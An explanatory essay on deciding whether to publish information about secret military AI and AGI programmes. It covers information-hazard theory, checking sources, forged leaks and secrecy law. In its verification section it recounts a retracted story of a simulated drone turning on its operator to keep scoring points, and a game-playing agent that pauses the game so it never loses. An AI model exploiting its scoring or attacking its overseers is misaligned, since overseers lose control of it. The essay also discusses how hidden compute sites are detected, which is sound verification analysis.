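# Deciding whether to publish: information hazards in reports on military AI and AGI programmes

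## What an information hazard is, and what reports on secret AI programmes contain

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term comes from philosophy, and people who study the risks of powerful technologies now use it when someone learns a fact that might benefit the public but might also help a hostile government. Secret work on artificial intelligence raises this problem. Armed forces keep many of their AI systems classified, and some analysts suspect states of hiding projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Journalists, researchers and forum users who come across claims about such programmes have to decide whether to repeat them.

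Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested in his own newsletter that a Chinese military complex could hide a secret AGI programme (*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*). The Financial Times had already reported on the complex, which covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argued that the site would suit a data centre for training AGI because it has room to grow, guards there would not attract attention, and a nearby lake could supply cooling. He added that a single large site would avoid the efficiency lost when developers split the training of a very large model between distant sites. His preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but he said a government committed to a covert programme would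 hide such evidence. That is reasonable, but it means the lack of evidence counts for almost nothing against his claim, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

A reader alarmed by this can post about it in two minutes, but deciding whether to post is harder, partly because a post would pass on several pieces of information at once.

### Bostrom's definition

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined the term as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information could do harm itself or help someone else to do it. He deliberately excluded false information because many of the ways it does damage are obvious. So if there is no data centre under the complex in Beijing, a post announcing one is not an information hazard in his sense. The post could still do plenty of harm, but the remedy is to correct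 the claim rather than withhold it.

Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms that information can do. It does not try to determine how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits, so citing it as an argument for secrecy overstates what it shows. In his closing discussion, Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response is no response, because the benefits of information may so far outweigh the harms that we still invest too little in gathering and spreading it. He noted that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and he cited Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that a country that is open even when others are not, at least in peacetime, ends up militarily stronger. He also raised the possibility that future technology will produce information whose misuse could end in existential catastrophe, and he did not choose between the two outlooks.

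LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, adds a similar warning to its short definition, that some information may be dangerous but excessive control of information is risky too. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, recommends the term "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. Applying the label to all biological research is unhelpful, and so is applying it to all Chinese or military AI. Anyone who wants to withhold information should be able to explain how releasing it would hurt people.

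Bostrom's typology helps with that. He sorted hazards first by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard needs no details, because the general idea, or the bare demonstration that a thing is possible, may be all that a capable developer requires. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that was already available and so spares an adversary a long search through the countless ways of doing harm. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as the way a rival firm organises its work. A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender: Bostrom mentions serious academics who avoid a subject because crackpots like it, and hidden AGI bases are exactly that kind of subject. (He also lists evocation hazards, where a vivid telling stirs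 up reactions that dry prose would not.)

Bostrom also sorted information hazards by their effects, which range from spoiled films to damaged markets. The important one for military AI is the enemy hazard, in which information makes an adversary stronger. In his example from weapons research, a country invents a weapon, spies obtain the plans, and the enemy builds its own and uses it against that country in the next war.

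### Harm to the reader and harm to the world

The definition of an information hazard covers information that harms the person who learns it. Bostrom's examples include a spoiler and a dying mother who hears of her son's death in a distant war. The definition also covers information that endangers other people. Studying the genome of a lethal virus does not harm the reader, but publishing it may help somebody make the virus. Convergence Analysis pointed out that some people mistakenly use the term only for information that harms the knower, a subset that has no settled name of its own.

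Forum users interested in AI safety responded to the confusion by coining the word "exfohazard" for information that harms the world if it spreads. Almost anything hazardous in a report on a secret AI programme is an exfohazard, because the information does little harm to the reader, who might learn, for example, that a hidden data centre exists.

In the discussion thread *publishing alignment research and infohazards*, a participant defined the new word "infohazard" as "information that should not be leaked", with advances in AI capabilities in mind. Information can be harmful in one respect and still be worth publishing, so the definition should not settle whether to publish it. The thread also includes the sceptical argument that few forums could keep out a determined government, so a forum restricted to a trusted circle might end up sharing its secrets only with the most capable and dangerous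 outsiders.

Deciding whether to publish also means deciding whose harm counts. Bostrom observed that when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard, though the rest of us may be glad of it. An official whose failed project is about to reach the newspapers is in much the same position. Under the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, a state may withhold information only where disclosure poses "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm" to a legitimate national security interest. Embarrassment to a government or an official is not a valid reason. The Principles are a non-binding standard for governments, but a blogger can also distinguish between harm to national security and embarrassment.

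### The parts of a report

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) is a good report to analyse. It describes a machine for making chips rather than an AI system, but the most advanced AI runs on such chips. The machine uses extreme ultraviolet light to etch circuits onto silicon, a technology that only the Dutch company ASML had mastered.

| Part | What Reuters published |
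|---|---|
| Existence | A secret state project has built a prototype |
| Aim | To make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines, without the United States in the supply chain |
| Scale and location | A high-security laboratory in Shenzhen; a prototype that fills nearly a whole factory floor; thousands of engineers across the country |
| Progress | The machine generates the light but has made no working chips; the official goal is 2028, and insiders think 2030 more realistic |
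| Methods | Hiring former ASML engineers, dismantling older machines, buying parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries |
| Failures and abuses | Failed attempts to match the size of ASML's machines; trouble obtaining precise optics; recruits working under false names |
| Who revealed it | Two people with knowledge of the project, and several others, all anonymous |

Secrecy rules already treat a programme's existence separately from its details. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explains that the Pentagon divides its most closely held programmes into "acknowledged" ones, whose existence officials may admit, and "unacknowledged" ones, whose existence is classified. The Tshwane Principles lean strongly towards openness about existence. Under them, a state should not keep secret that it has or is acquiring nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, though it may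 keep the details of their manufacture secret. AGI is not such a weapon in any settled legal sense, so the rule applies to it only by analogy, but the reasoning carries over well enough because citizens cannot debate a policy they have never heard of. Revealing that a programme exists is risky mostly because of how rivals may respond and because, if the programme has succeeded, it proves that success is possible.

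A programme's aim is often public. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes state-funded Chinese institutes pursuing AGI by letting AI systems learn from real surroundings, and names the city and the institutions involved. When a programme is covert, outsiders usually have to infer its aim, as Webster did from acreage and a lake. Stating an aim doesn't show anyone how to build anything, but the danger is that a wrong inference leads readers to mistake an ordinary command bunker for a bid for AGI.

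Information about a programme's scale is valuable to the public because outsiders know so little about it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, estimates that investigators can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the remainder. That leaves about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would be difficult to hide, but nobody can fully rule one out. A credible figure for a particular programme's size would reduce that uncertainty.

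Exact coordinates could serve as a target list now that people are publicly discussing strikes on data centres. In September 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that a former Obama-era national security adviser wanted the United States to consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. Any state able to carry out such a strike has its own satellites, so a blogger may add nothing to what it knows. But a post can usually convey a programme's size without a map, so the public loses little if the location is left out.

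News of progress can change policy, which is a reason both to publish it and to be careful. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. If the Reuters account is right, governments that relied on export controls to hold China back have less time than they thought, and their voters have reason to ask about it. A rival may also hurry in response to the same dates. Generating a beam of light is still a long way from making a working chip, and a post that leaves this out will lead readers to overestimate China's progress.

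Methods carry the clearest hazard. Technical methods, meaning how the machine or model works, are the standard example of a data hazard, and the Tshwane Principles let states withhold information about how weapons systems are produced. Most readers can judge a programme without these details. Methods of acquisition are harder to classify because describing them can help both enforcement and evasion. When Reuters described second-hand parts and go-betweens that mask the final buyer, it gave export-control officials information they could act on and other would-be evaders a method to copy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a comparable split for research papers, with a four-level ladder of disclosure that separates openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. A writer on a secret programme can similarly say how anyone knows it exists without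 explaining how it works.

Among failures, technical setbacks also need separating from misconduct and dangerous errors. From a setback such as the shortage of optics in Shenzhen, an adversary can learn where the programme is weak and where to press. Reports of misconduct and dangerous errors seldom help anyone build anything, and the public interest in them is greatest. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, relayed a CNN report of such an error. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Readers can understand why this matters without learning anything about the software that an enemy could exploit.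 For the worst abuses, the Tshwane Principles allow no balancing: a state may never withhold information on gross violations of human rights or serious violations of the laws of war.

The identity of whoever revealed the programme is the least useful part of a report to publish. Bostrom calls the danger to that person a knowing-too-much hazard, in which possessing information makes someone a target. Exposing one whistleblower would also discourage others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, relies on whistleblowers to reveal secret chip clusters and forbidden research that state intelligence might miss, and on the fear of whistleblowers to deter violations. Readers do need some idea of how a source could know, so Reuters described its main sources as two people with knowledge of the project. Even with that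 caution, an anecdote about one engineer's surprise at his false identity card could help an investigator work out who told it.

### A precedent for publishing in part

The United States sorted information about a secret programme this way in August 1945. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, a technical history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes the rules behind it, which were the first written for declassifying information on the bomb. Smyth could include what people already knew, what was fairly obvious, and what had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic physics met these rules easily, while much of the chemistry and engineering stayed secret.

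The scientists who proposed the Smyth Report wanted citizens to have the facts they would need for decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted clear limits on what the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on it could say, because he expected vague limits to produce endless leaks. Smyth later wrote that events had proved the security argument right, but he was hardly a neutral judge, and opponents at the time thought the report gave too much away to the Soviet Union. A partial account can also mislead even when it is accurate. Wellerstein recounts that the report's emphasis on physics carried over into later histories, which neglected the chemists, metallurgists and engineers without whom there would have been no bomb.

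Groves's staff also had the advantage of seeing the whole project when they decided what to cut. An outsider, such as a blogger, has only a few fragments and cannot tell which of them somebody else is missing. Readers can also work out an omitted detail from the ones left in, so leaving out the name of a site achieves little if the post describes the lake beside it.

So a writer has to decide whether each part of a report may be discussed, and then whether the parts may be discussed together. The writer first checks where the report came from and whether it is true, since there is no point in weighing the release of something false, and also checks the legal position of anyone who repeats it. The next step is to consider how each part could do harm, including through its effect on an arms race. What people already know and who will read the post can reduce or increase that harm, so the writer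 has to settle both before weighing the harm against the benefits. After that, it makes sense to consult others, a step for which the AI safety community has tried out its own rules, and then to choose what to publish, where and when.

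## Checking a report's source, truth and legal status

A false report has almost none of the value that could justify publishing it. Citizens gain nothing by debating a programme that does not exist, and officials who act on an invented test result waste their time at best. But a false report can still do some of the same harm as a true one, because a government may speed up its own weapons work based on what it believes about a rival, and it can believe a false report just as easily. Checking whether a report is true therefore comes before weighing harm against benefit. It is also the step with the least downside, because a writer can still post after waiting a day but can't take back a claim once it is posted.

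Requiring proof before publication would be too strict, because outsiders can rarely prove that a secret programme exists, and the rule would help whoever is keeping it secret. A more workable aim is to assess how well the evidence supports each part of a claim, and to assert each part only as strongly as the evidence allows.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone that the Air Force was training in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. The drone earned points for destroying missiles, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. When the trainers penalised it for that, he said, it destroyed the communications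 tower that carried the operator's orders.

The society's write-up of the conference described the story as "one simulated test". Vice, Insider and Fox News ran headlines on it, and the Vice article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to the British broadcaster Channel 4. A day later Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested weaponised AI in this way, even in simulation.

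The reporters had quoted him correctly and given his correct post, and he had spoken in front of an audience, so a check on the quotation would have passed. But nobody had a second witness or any record of the test. Every headline relied on his remarks alone, so more headlines would not have added any evidence.

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, which first ran as a report of a real test, pointed out some of the warning signs in the story at the time. It was unclear when the test had taken place or in what kind of simulation. It was also odd that the designers would dock the drone points for attacking its own side when they could have blocked such attacks altogether.

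The Air Force quickly denied the story, but its denial is weak evidence because it had an obvious interest in making one. The War Zone also pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure simulation at a single base. The only source's withdrawal of the story is much stronger evidence. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) gives a fair account of the remaining doubt: the fact-checkers could not verify every simulation the Air Force or its partners might have run, but they had no evidence that this one took place.

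Specialists had been sceptical from the start. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained that AI systems trained by trial and error often do surprising things. Usually they take an instruction too literally or exploit a flaw in the scoring, without any higher-level understanding that they have a controller to turn on. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose. Hamilton's story combined this real behaviour with a film plot, which is probably why so many people believed it.

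The story did modest damage that was hard to repair. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that it confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military on AI. The retraction did not change their minds, because they thought such an event could have happened anyway. Shanahan also felt that Hamilton, who had been trying to make a point about safety, received a great deal of unfair criticism. The public gained very little from the false part of the story. Hamilton's warning about badly chosen goals was sound, and would have been just as sound as a thought experiment, though it would not have made headlines.

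### Beijing Military City

Joe Webster's suggestion that a Chinese military complex could hide an AGI data centre is harder to deal with. He never said the data centre exists, so there is no error to retract. He drew one inference from another, and a reader has to consider each separately.

According to AsiaNews (2025), the Financial Times reported in January 2025 that satellite images showed construction some 30 km south-west of Beijing, and that US officials believed the site would be a wartime command centre. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) repeated the words of Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who saw "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways". Global Construction Review carried a former intelligence official's more confident view that the site's size and partly buried design suggest a replacement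 for a Cold War command complex in the Western Hills. All three outlets were passing on the same Financial Times article, so they count as one source.

The images show a very large building site with signs of digging. People with relevant experience, some of them anonymous, inferred that it is a command centre. Webster accepted that inference, then proposed that the complex might also, "or even primarily", be cover for an AI data centre. His case rested largely on the site's space, its guards and its lake, which he thought might also partly mask the heat. A command centre would need the space and guards anyway, so they show only that a data centre would fit there, as it would in many other places.

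Webster openly acknowledged the limits of his review and the lack of public evidence. His newsletter, the China-Russia Report, mainly covers relations between Beijing and Moscow, and only occasionally AI. A reader who meets the claim second-hand should go back to his post, because a summary can easily lose the caveats. The picture of excavators digging at the complex is captioned as generated by ChatGPT, and anyone who reposts it without the caption is creating false evidence.

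His point that a covert programme would hide its traces cannot support the claim. Suppose someone starts with a probability *p* that the site hides an AI data centre, and thinks the builders would have a probability *c* of hiding every sign of it. After a search finds nothing, the probability that the data centre exists should be *pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*). If *p* is 5 percent and *c* is one half, it falls to about 2.6 percent. If the builders are certain to hide everything, *c* is 1 and the probability stays at 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but no value of *c* raises the probability above *p*.

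Concealment is imperfect in practice, so someone could test the claim by checking its consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what a large data centre looks like from above: big flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across. Satellite images cannot show the chips inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of inspection methods, says satellites are also unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. It suggests supplementing them with thermal imaging and geophysical detection of underground construction.

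Burying the halls would hide them, but they would still need to draw electricity and release heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, though deliberate concealment can defeat the methods. At the same ratio, a site with 100,000 of those chips would need around 100 megawatts. A command bunker also has generators and cooling, so finding them would not show that the site holds chips, but finding a power supply far larger than a bunker could use would be evidence that it does. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the whole complex covers about six square kilometres, so a determined amateur could afford to look.

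Beijing Military City may also be an unlikely place to hide an AGI data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares ways of concealing a large cluster and finds ordinary industrial buildings the easiest, because deliveries and staff attract no notice there. Intelligence analysts in Washington were already studying Beijing Military City. Webster could reply, and may be right, that a command centre would account for the security and that bunkers would protect the chips from attack, which matters if they are valuable enough. A writer can still report the complex and the official view of its purpose, but should label the AGI data centre as one analyst's conjecture in the same sentence that mentions it.

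### The PLA Daily article

On 21 January 2025 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI". Its authors, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. A researcher posted an annotated English translation in 2026. The document is genuine and its authors are known, but it is difficult to determine what they meant.

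The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, which handles many different tasks, as a chatbot does. A plan to build artificial general intelligence would alarm foreign governments, while a plan to spread general-purpose AI through factories and offices is ordinary industrial policy.

Much of the dispute over whether China's government is pursuing AGI is about whether a Chinese term means AGI or general-purpose AI. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argued that AGI defines the Communist Party's AI strategy. He partly relied on a line in the State Council's 2017 AI plan about mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence". If the drafters meant general-purpose AI, the line is much weaker evidence for his claim. Specialists knew about this ambiguity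 before Johnson wrote, and *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) discusses the choice between "AGI" and "general AI" at the start of its first chapter.

Most Western experts who have looked into the question doubt that China has a central drive for AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, found little evidence of one in 2025, though he acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. Kyle Chan of RAND reached a similar view in February 2026, noting that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Evidence against the experts' view includes the state-backed institutes in Wuhan that CSET described and a statement by the founder of the AI company DeepSeek that AGI is its destination.

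These findings conflict less than they seem to. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to define AGI and specify who in China they mean. Her cautionary example is a Shanghai bar called AGI Bar, whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles". A company can want AGI, and a city can fund institutes that work towards it, without the central government having a secret programme. The absence of AGI from published plans doesn't rule out a secret programme either.

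In the PLA Daily article, the authors spelled out the ambiguous Chinese term once and then used the English letters "AGI" throughout. The translator took this as a sign that they meant the transformative kind. The content mostly supports this reading. An editor's note defines AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, and the authors ask whether people could control something cleverer than themselves. But they also call today's large language models a representative form of AGI, which fits the weaker meaning better, and the editor's afterword goes back to the ambiguous Chinese term. The translator's reading seems right for the main argument but doubtful for some of the sentences.

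The article shows that two senior military academics were thinking seriously about AGI by early 2025. They argued that it could increase the risk of war by rewarding whoever strikes first, and that commanders might overestimate an enemy's AGI because nobody has experience with it. They wanted humans to keep control and China to prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary with AGI. The paper's editors review its contents for agreement with military and party positions, so the two academics were not writing independently, but a discussion column does not carry the authority of an order.

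The article gives no evidence of a programme and mentions no laboratory, budget or computing site. The translator found no visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing over the next year turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. The article supports the headline "Chinese military academics warned that AGI could escape human control", but not "China's army is building AGI". The difference matters because a US commission has already called for a national AGI project, based on evidence about China that *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* considers thin.

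The authors made a small sourcing mistake when they credited Cornell University with a study in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated wars. The researchers were at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution. Cornell only hosts the website where they had posted the paper.

### Checks before repeating a claim

The same few checks would have caught most of these problems, and none requires secret access:

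- Trace the claim to its earliest version, in the original language if possible, and read that version to the end. Corrections and caveats tend to sit near the bottom.
- Count witnesses and records. Articles that rely on the same interview or the same images count once.
- Ask how the source could know. Rank is a poor substitute for having been in the room, and an expert on one subject may be guessing about another.
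- Write down what someone observed and what someone concluded from it, on separate lines, and keep every "may" and "possible" attached to its claim.
- Ask for the details a real event would have, such as a date and a place, and ask a specialist whether the story makes technical sense.
- Decide what finding would show the claim to be false. If the answer is that nothing could, the post should present it as speculation or leave it out.
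- For a translation, ask a second reader of the language about the words on which the claim depends, preferably someone who has no theory to defend.

A writer who asks the organisation involved about a claim reveals what the writer knows. This hardly matters if the claim came from a public speech, but it can matter a great deal if it came from a confidential source. In that case, it may be better to check the claim against public records first.

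### Planted and repeated false leaks

Deliberate fakes are harder to catch because their makers design them to pass such checks. In January 2026 an anonymous "whistleblower" on Reddit accused a food delivery company of scoring its drivers by how desperate they were for work. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the journalist Casey Newton describes contacting the poster, who sent him a photograph of an employee badge and a supposedly confidential 18-page report. The report was full of charts and formulas, and it fooled him at first.

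Newton became suspicious when the source could not name a single colleague who might help him understand the report. He ran the badge through Google's Gemini, which can detect a hidden watermark in images made by Google's tools, and it identified the badge as AI-made. A negative result would have meant little, since other companies' image generators do not leave Google's watermark. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company told him that firms don't write documents like this one that gather every misdeed in one place. When Newton asked for a real name, the source said goodbye and deleted his account. Some news outlets had by then lent the allegations credibility, according to *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026).

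The hoax shows that volume and technical detail are now much weaker evidence that a leak about a secret AI programme is real. People who worry about an AI company hiding a breakthrough have suggested that an insider could prove it with logs, research outputs or a large volume of internal correspondence. That was good advice when fabricating 18 technical pages took weeks, but Newton observed that AI tools can now do it in minutes. A source whom the reporter can identify, and whose access someone else can confirm, has therefore become more valuable, but a frightened source least wants to be identified or have their access checked.

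False leaks also make true ones less believable. If the public sees *g* genuine leaks and *f* fakes that look equally convincing, the chance that any one of them is genuine is *g* / (*g* + *f*). That chance is one in two with ten of each, but one in ten with ten genuine leaks and ninety fakes. At those odds, a sensible reader will ignore the next whistleblower, who may be telling the truth. A company or government with something to hide therefore has a motive to plant fakes about itself, though nobody has shown that an AI developer has done so.

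States have used related methods. Newton recalled that two days before the final vote in France's 2017 presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, mixing forged messages with authentic ones to make the forgeries more believable. But once people find a forgery in a collection, they can also dismiss the authentic documents. The more fakes people know about, the easier it is to dismiss a true recording or document, an effect the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend".

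Sincere people who repeat a shaky rumour about a hidden data centre every few months have much the same effect as a hoaxer, because officials come to expect the next report to be false too. A writer who has repeated something false should therefore correct it on the original post, where later readers will find it, and explain which part was wrong. If a reported test did not happen, for example, the correction should say that rather than call the whole subject a hoax, which would dismiss the true part as well.

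### Repeating secrets under US law

A report can pass every other check and still be legally risky to repeat. In the United States, the risk depends largely on where the information came from, and analysis of public material is generally safe. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aviation industry for contacts in Germany, because his material came from sources lawfully open to anyone. US secrecy law poses even less risk to a blogger who studies commercial satellite images of Beijing.

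The United States has no general law against publishing classified information, but the Espionage Act of 1917 covers information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it has been marked classified. A person who holds such information without authorisation commits a crime by wilfully passing it to someone not entitled to receive it, if they have reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum sentence is ten years. A separate statute expressly forbids publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence. The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons data even when a private citizen works it out, as the government argued in 1979 against The Progressive magazine.

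Read literally, the Espionage Act could apply to a newspaper, and perhaps to a forum user who reposts the newspaper's documents. The government has never won a trial against a news organisation under it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a broadcaster that aired an illegally recorded call on a matter of public concern, because the broadcaster had played no part in the recording, but the case did not involve national security. In 2005 prosecutors charged two pro-Israel lobbyists under the Espionage Act for passing on what officials had told them, then dropped the case four years later. In 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. A guilty plea sets no binding precedent, but the case showed that prosecutors were willing to prosecute someone who published.

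The risk is much higher for writers who help a source break into a computer or remove documents, because they may become parties to the source's crime. It is also much higher for writers who hold, or have held, a security clearance, because they have signed a lifelong promise of secrecy. Officials treat leaked information as classified even after newspapers have published it, so a former defence contractor may be unable to confirm on a forum what other users are discussing.

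Many AGI projects belong to companies, where trade secret law and employment contracts matter more than espionage law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but this immunity doesn't cover posting the secret online.

### The Pentagon Papers

Stopping publication in advance is much harder for the US government than punishing it afterwards. In June 1971 the New York Times began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied. The government obtained a temporary order to stop the Times and tried to stop the Washington Post as well. Within three weeks of the first article, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers.

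The court's short joint opinion held that the government bears a "heavy burden" when it asks a judge to forbid publication (a prior restraint), and that it had not met this burden. The justices in the majority gave different reasons. Potter Stewart would have required proof that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Byron White agreed with the result but noted that the government could still prosecute later. It did prosecute Ellsberg, but a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct. Under this decision, a publisher has a good chance of being able to publish but could still be prosecuted afterwards.

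Solicitor General Erwin Griswold had argued the government's side. He gave the justices a sealed brief listing eleven items he considered especially dangerous, and he told them that publication would affect lives and the effort to bring prisoners of war home. In 1989 he wrote in the Washington Post that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication. He had come to think that officials classify far too much and are mainly concerned with avoiding embarrassment.

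Griswold had predicted the harm himself, so this is strong evidence that officials exaggerate. It is weaker evidence about secret AI programmes, because he was writing about past events and made exceptions for details of weapons systems and for plans and negotiations still under way. The Pentagon Papers covered events only up to 1968, three years before newspapers published them. A report on a working military AI system, or on an AGI project during a training run, may fall within his exceptions, but an account of a cancelled project or of last year's accident probably would not.

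### Britain, and official channels for whistleblowers

British law protects publishers less. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a journalist or blogger who receives protected information from a leak can commit an offence by passing it on. For defence information, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging and that the person knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that it would be. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The National Security Act 2023 allows a life sentence for disclosing protected information for a purpose the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the country. Neither Act includes a public interest defence, although the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, recommended one in 2020.

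The law in the source's country may matter more than the law in the writer's. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", which is a vague phrase. A blogger in London who quotes an engineer in Shenzhen takes little risk but may put the engineer in serious danger.

Insiders in the United States can report wrongdoing without going to the press. Employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who serves as an internal watchdog, and through that office to the intelligence committees of Congress. Other federal employees may also give classified information to an inspector general. The law forbids retaliation against people who use these routes, but it does not protect someone who gives classified information to a reporter. Confidence in inspectors general has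 fallen since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to their superiors. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects many workers who expose wrongdoing, but it excludes the intelligence services and any disclosure that is itself a crime. An outsider who hears from an insider can help by suggesting a lawyer and an official channel before discussing publication. Official channels can fail, and the people who run them are sometimes involved in the wrongdoing, but trying one first still puts the source in a better position.

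### Pressure on national security reporters

The written law has changed little since Griswold's article, but enforcement in the United States has become more aggressive. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a Biden-era policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations. In October the Pentagon asked journalists to acknowledge that it could treat them as security risks and withdraw their passes if they solicited unauthorised information. Nearly all the major news organisations refused and handed in their passes, and the New York Times sued in December.

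On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covers the federal workforce, and took her phone and computers. Weeks earlier, she had written that more than a thousand current and former federal employees had contacted her. The agents were investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents, and told her she was not the target. A 1980 law generally protects journalists' working materials from search warrants, with an exception for suspected offences involving national defence information.

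The search matters to anyone deciding whether to post about a secret programme, even if no prosecution follows. Investigators who take a phone to find one source can find the others on it. A newspaper can send lawyers to court to get the devices back, as the Post did a week after the search, but a blogger usually cannot. So a writer with a confidential source needs to get legal advice and decide which records to keep before the first message about publication. Deleting records after an investigation begins may itself be a crime.

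## Identifying how publication could cause harm

A report can be true and legal to repeat and still help someone do harm. A general feeling that a report is dangerous is hard to act on, so a writer should try to work out who would do what after reading which sentence. Publication can lead directly to harm by supplying a missing method, showing that something can be done, drawing attention to a neglected option, or exposing sources, defences or people. (It can also make a rival government hurry, which should be judged separately.) Deleting a sentence or two removes some of these risks but barely reduces others.

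### Which sentences carry the risk

If someone who could cause harm lacks a method, the hazard is in the sentences that explain how to do something, such as those giving designs, quantities, suppliers or the order of steps, and cutting them usually removes it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the most hazardous piece is the one hardest to find. That piece may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result, so it makes sense to cut details of method even when they look dull.

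The sentence that reports a success, often the headline, is enough to show readers that something can be done. In 2001 Australian researchers working on mouse control reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way. Cutting the laboratory procedure from the paper would still have revealed that result. People working on defences against smallpox needed the result too, so no edit could have removed the hazard without also removing the warning. Some experts thought the paper had prompted useful work on smallpox drugs.

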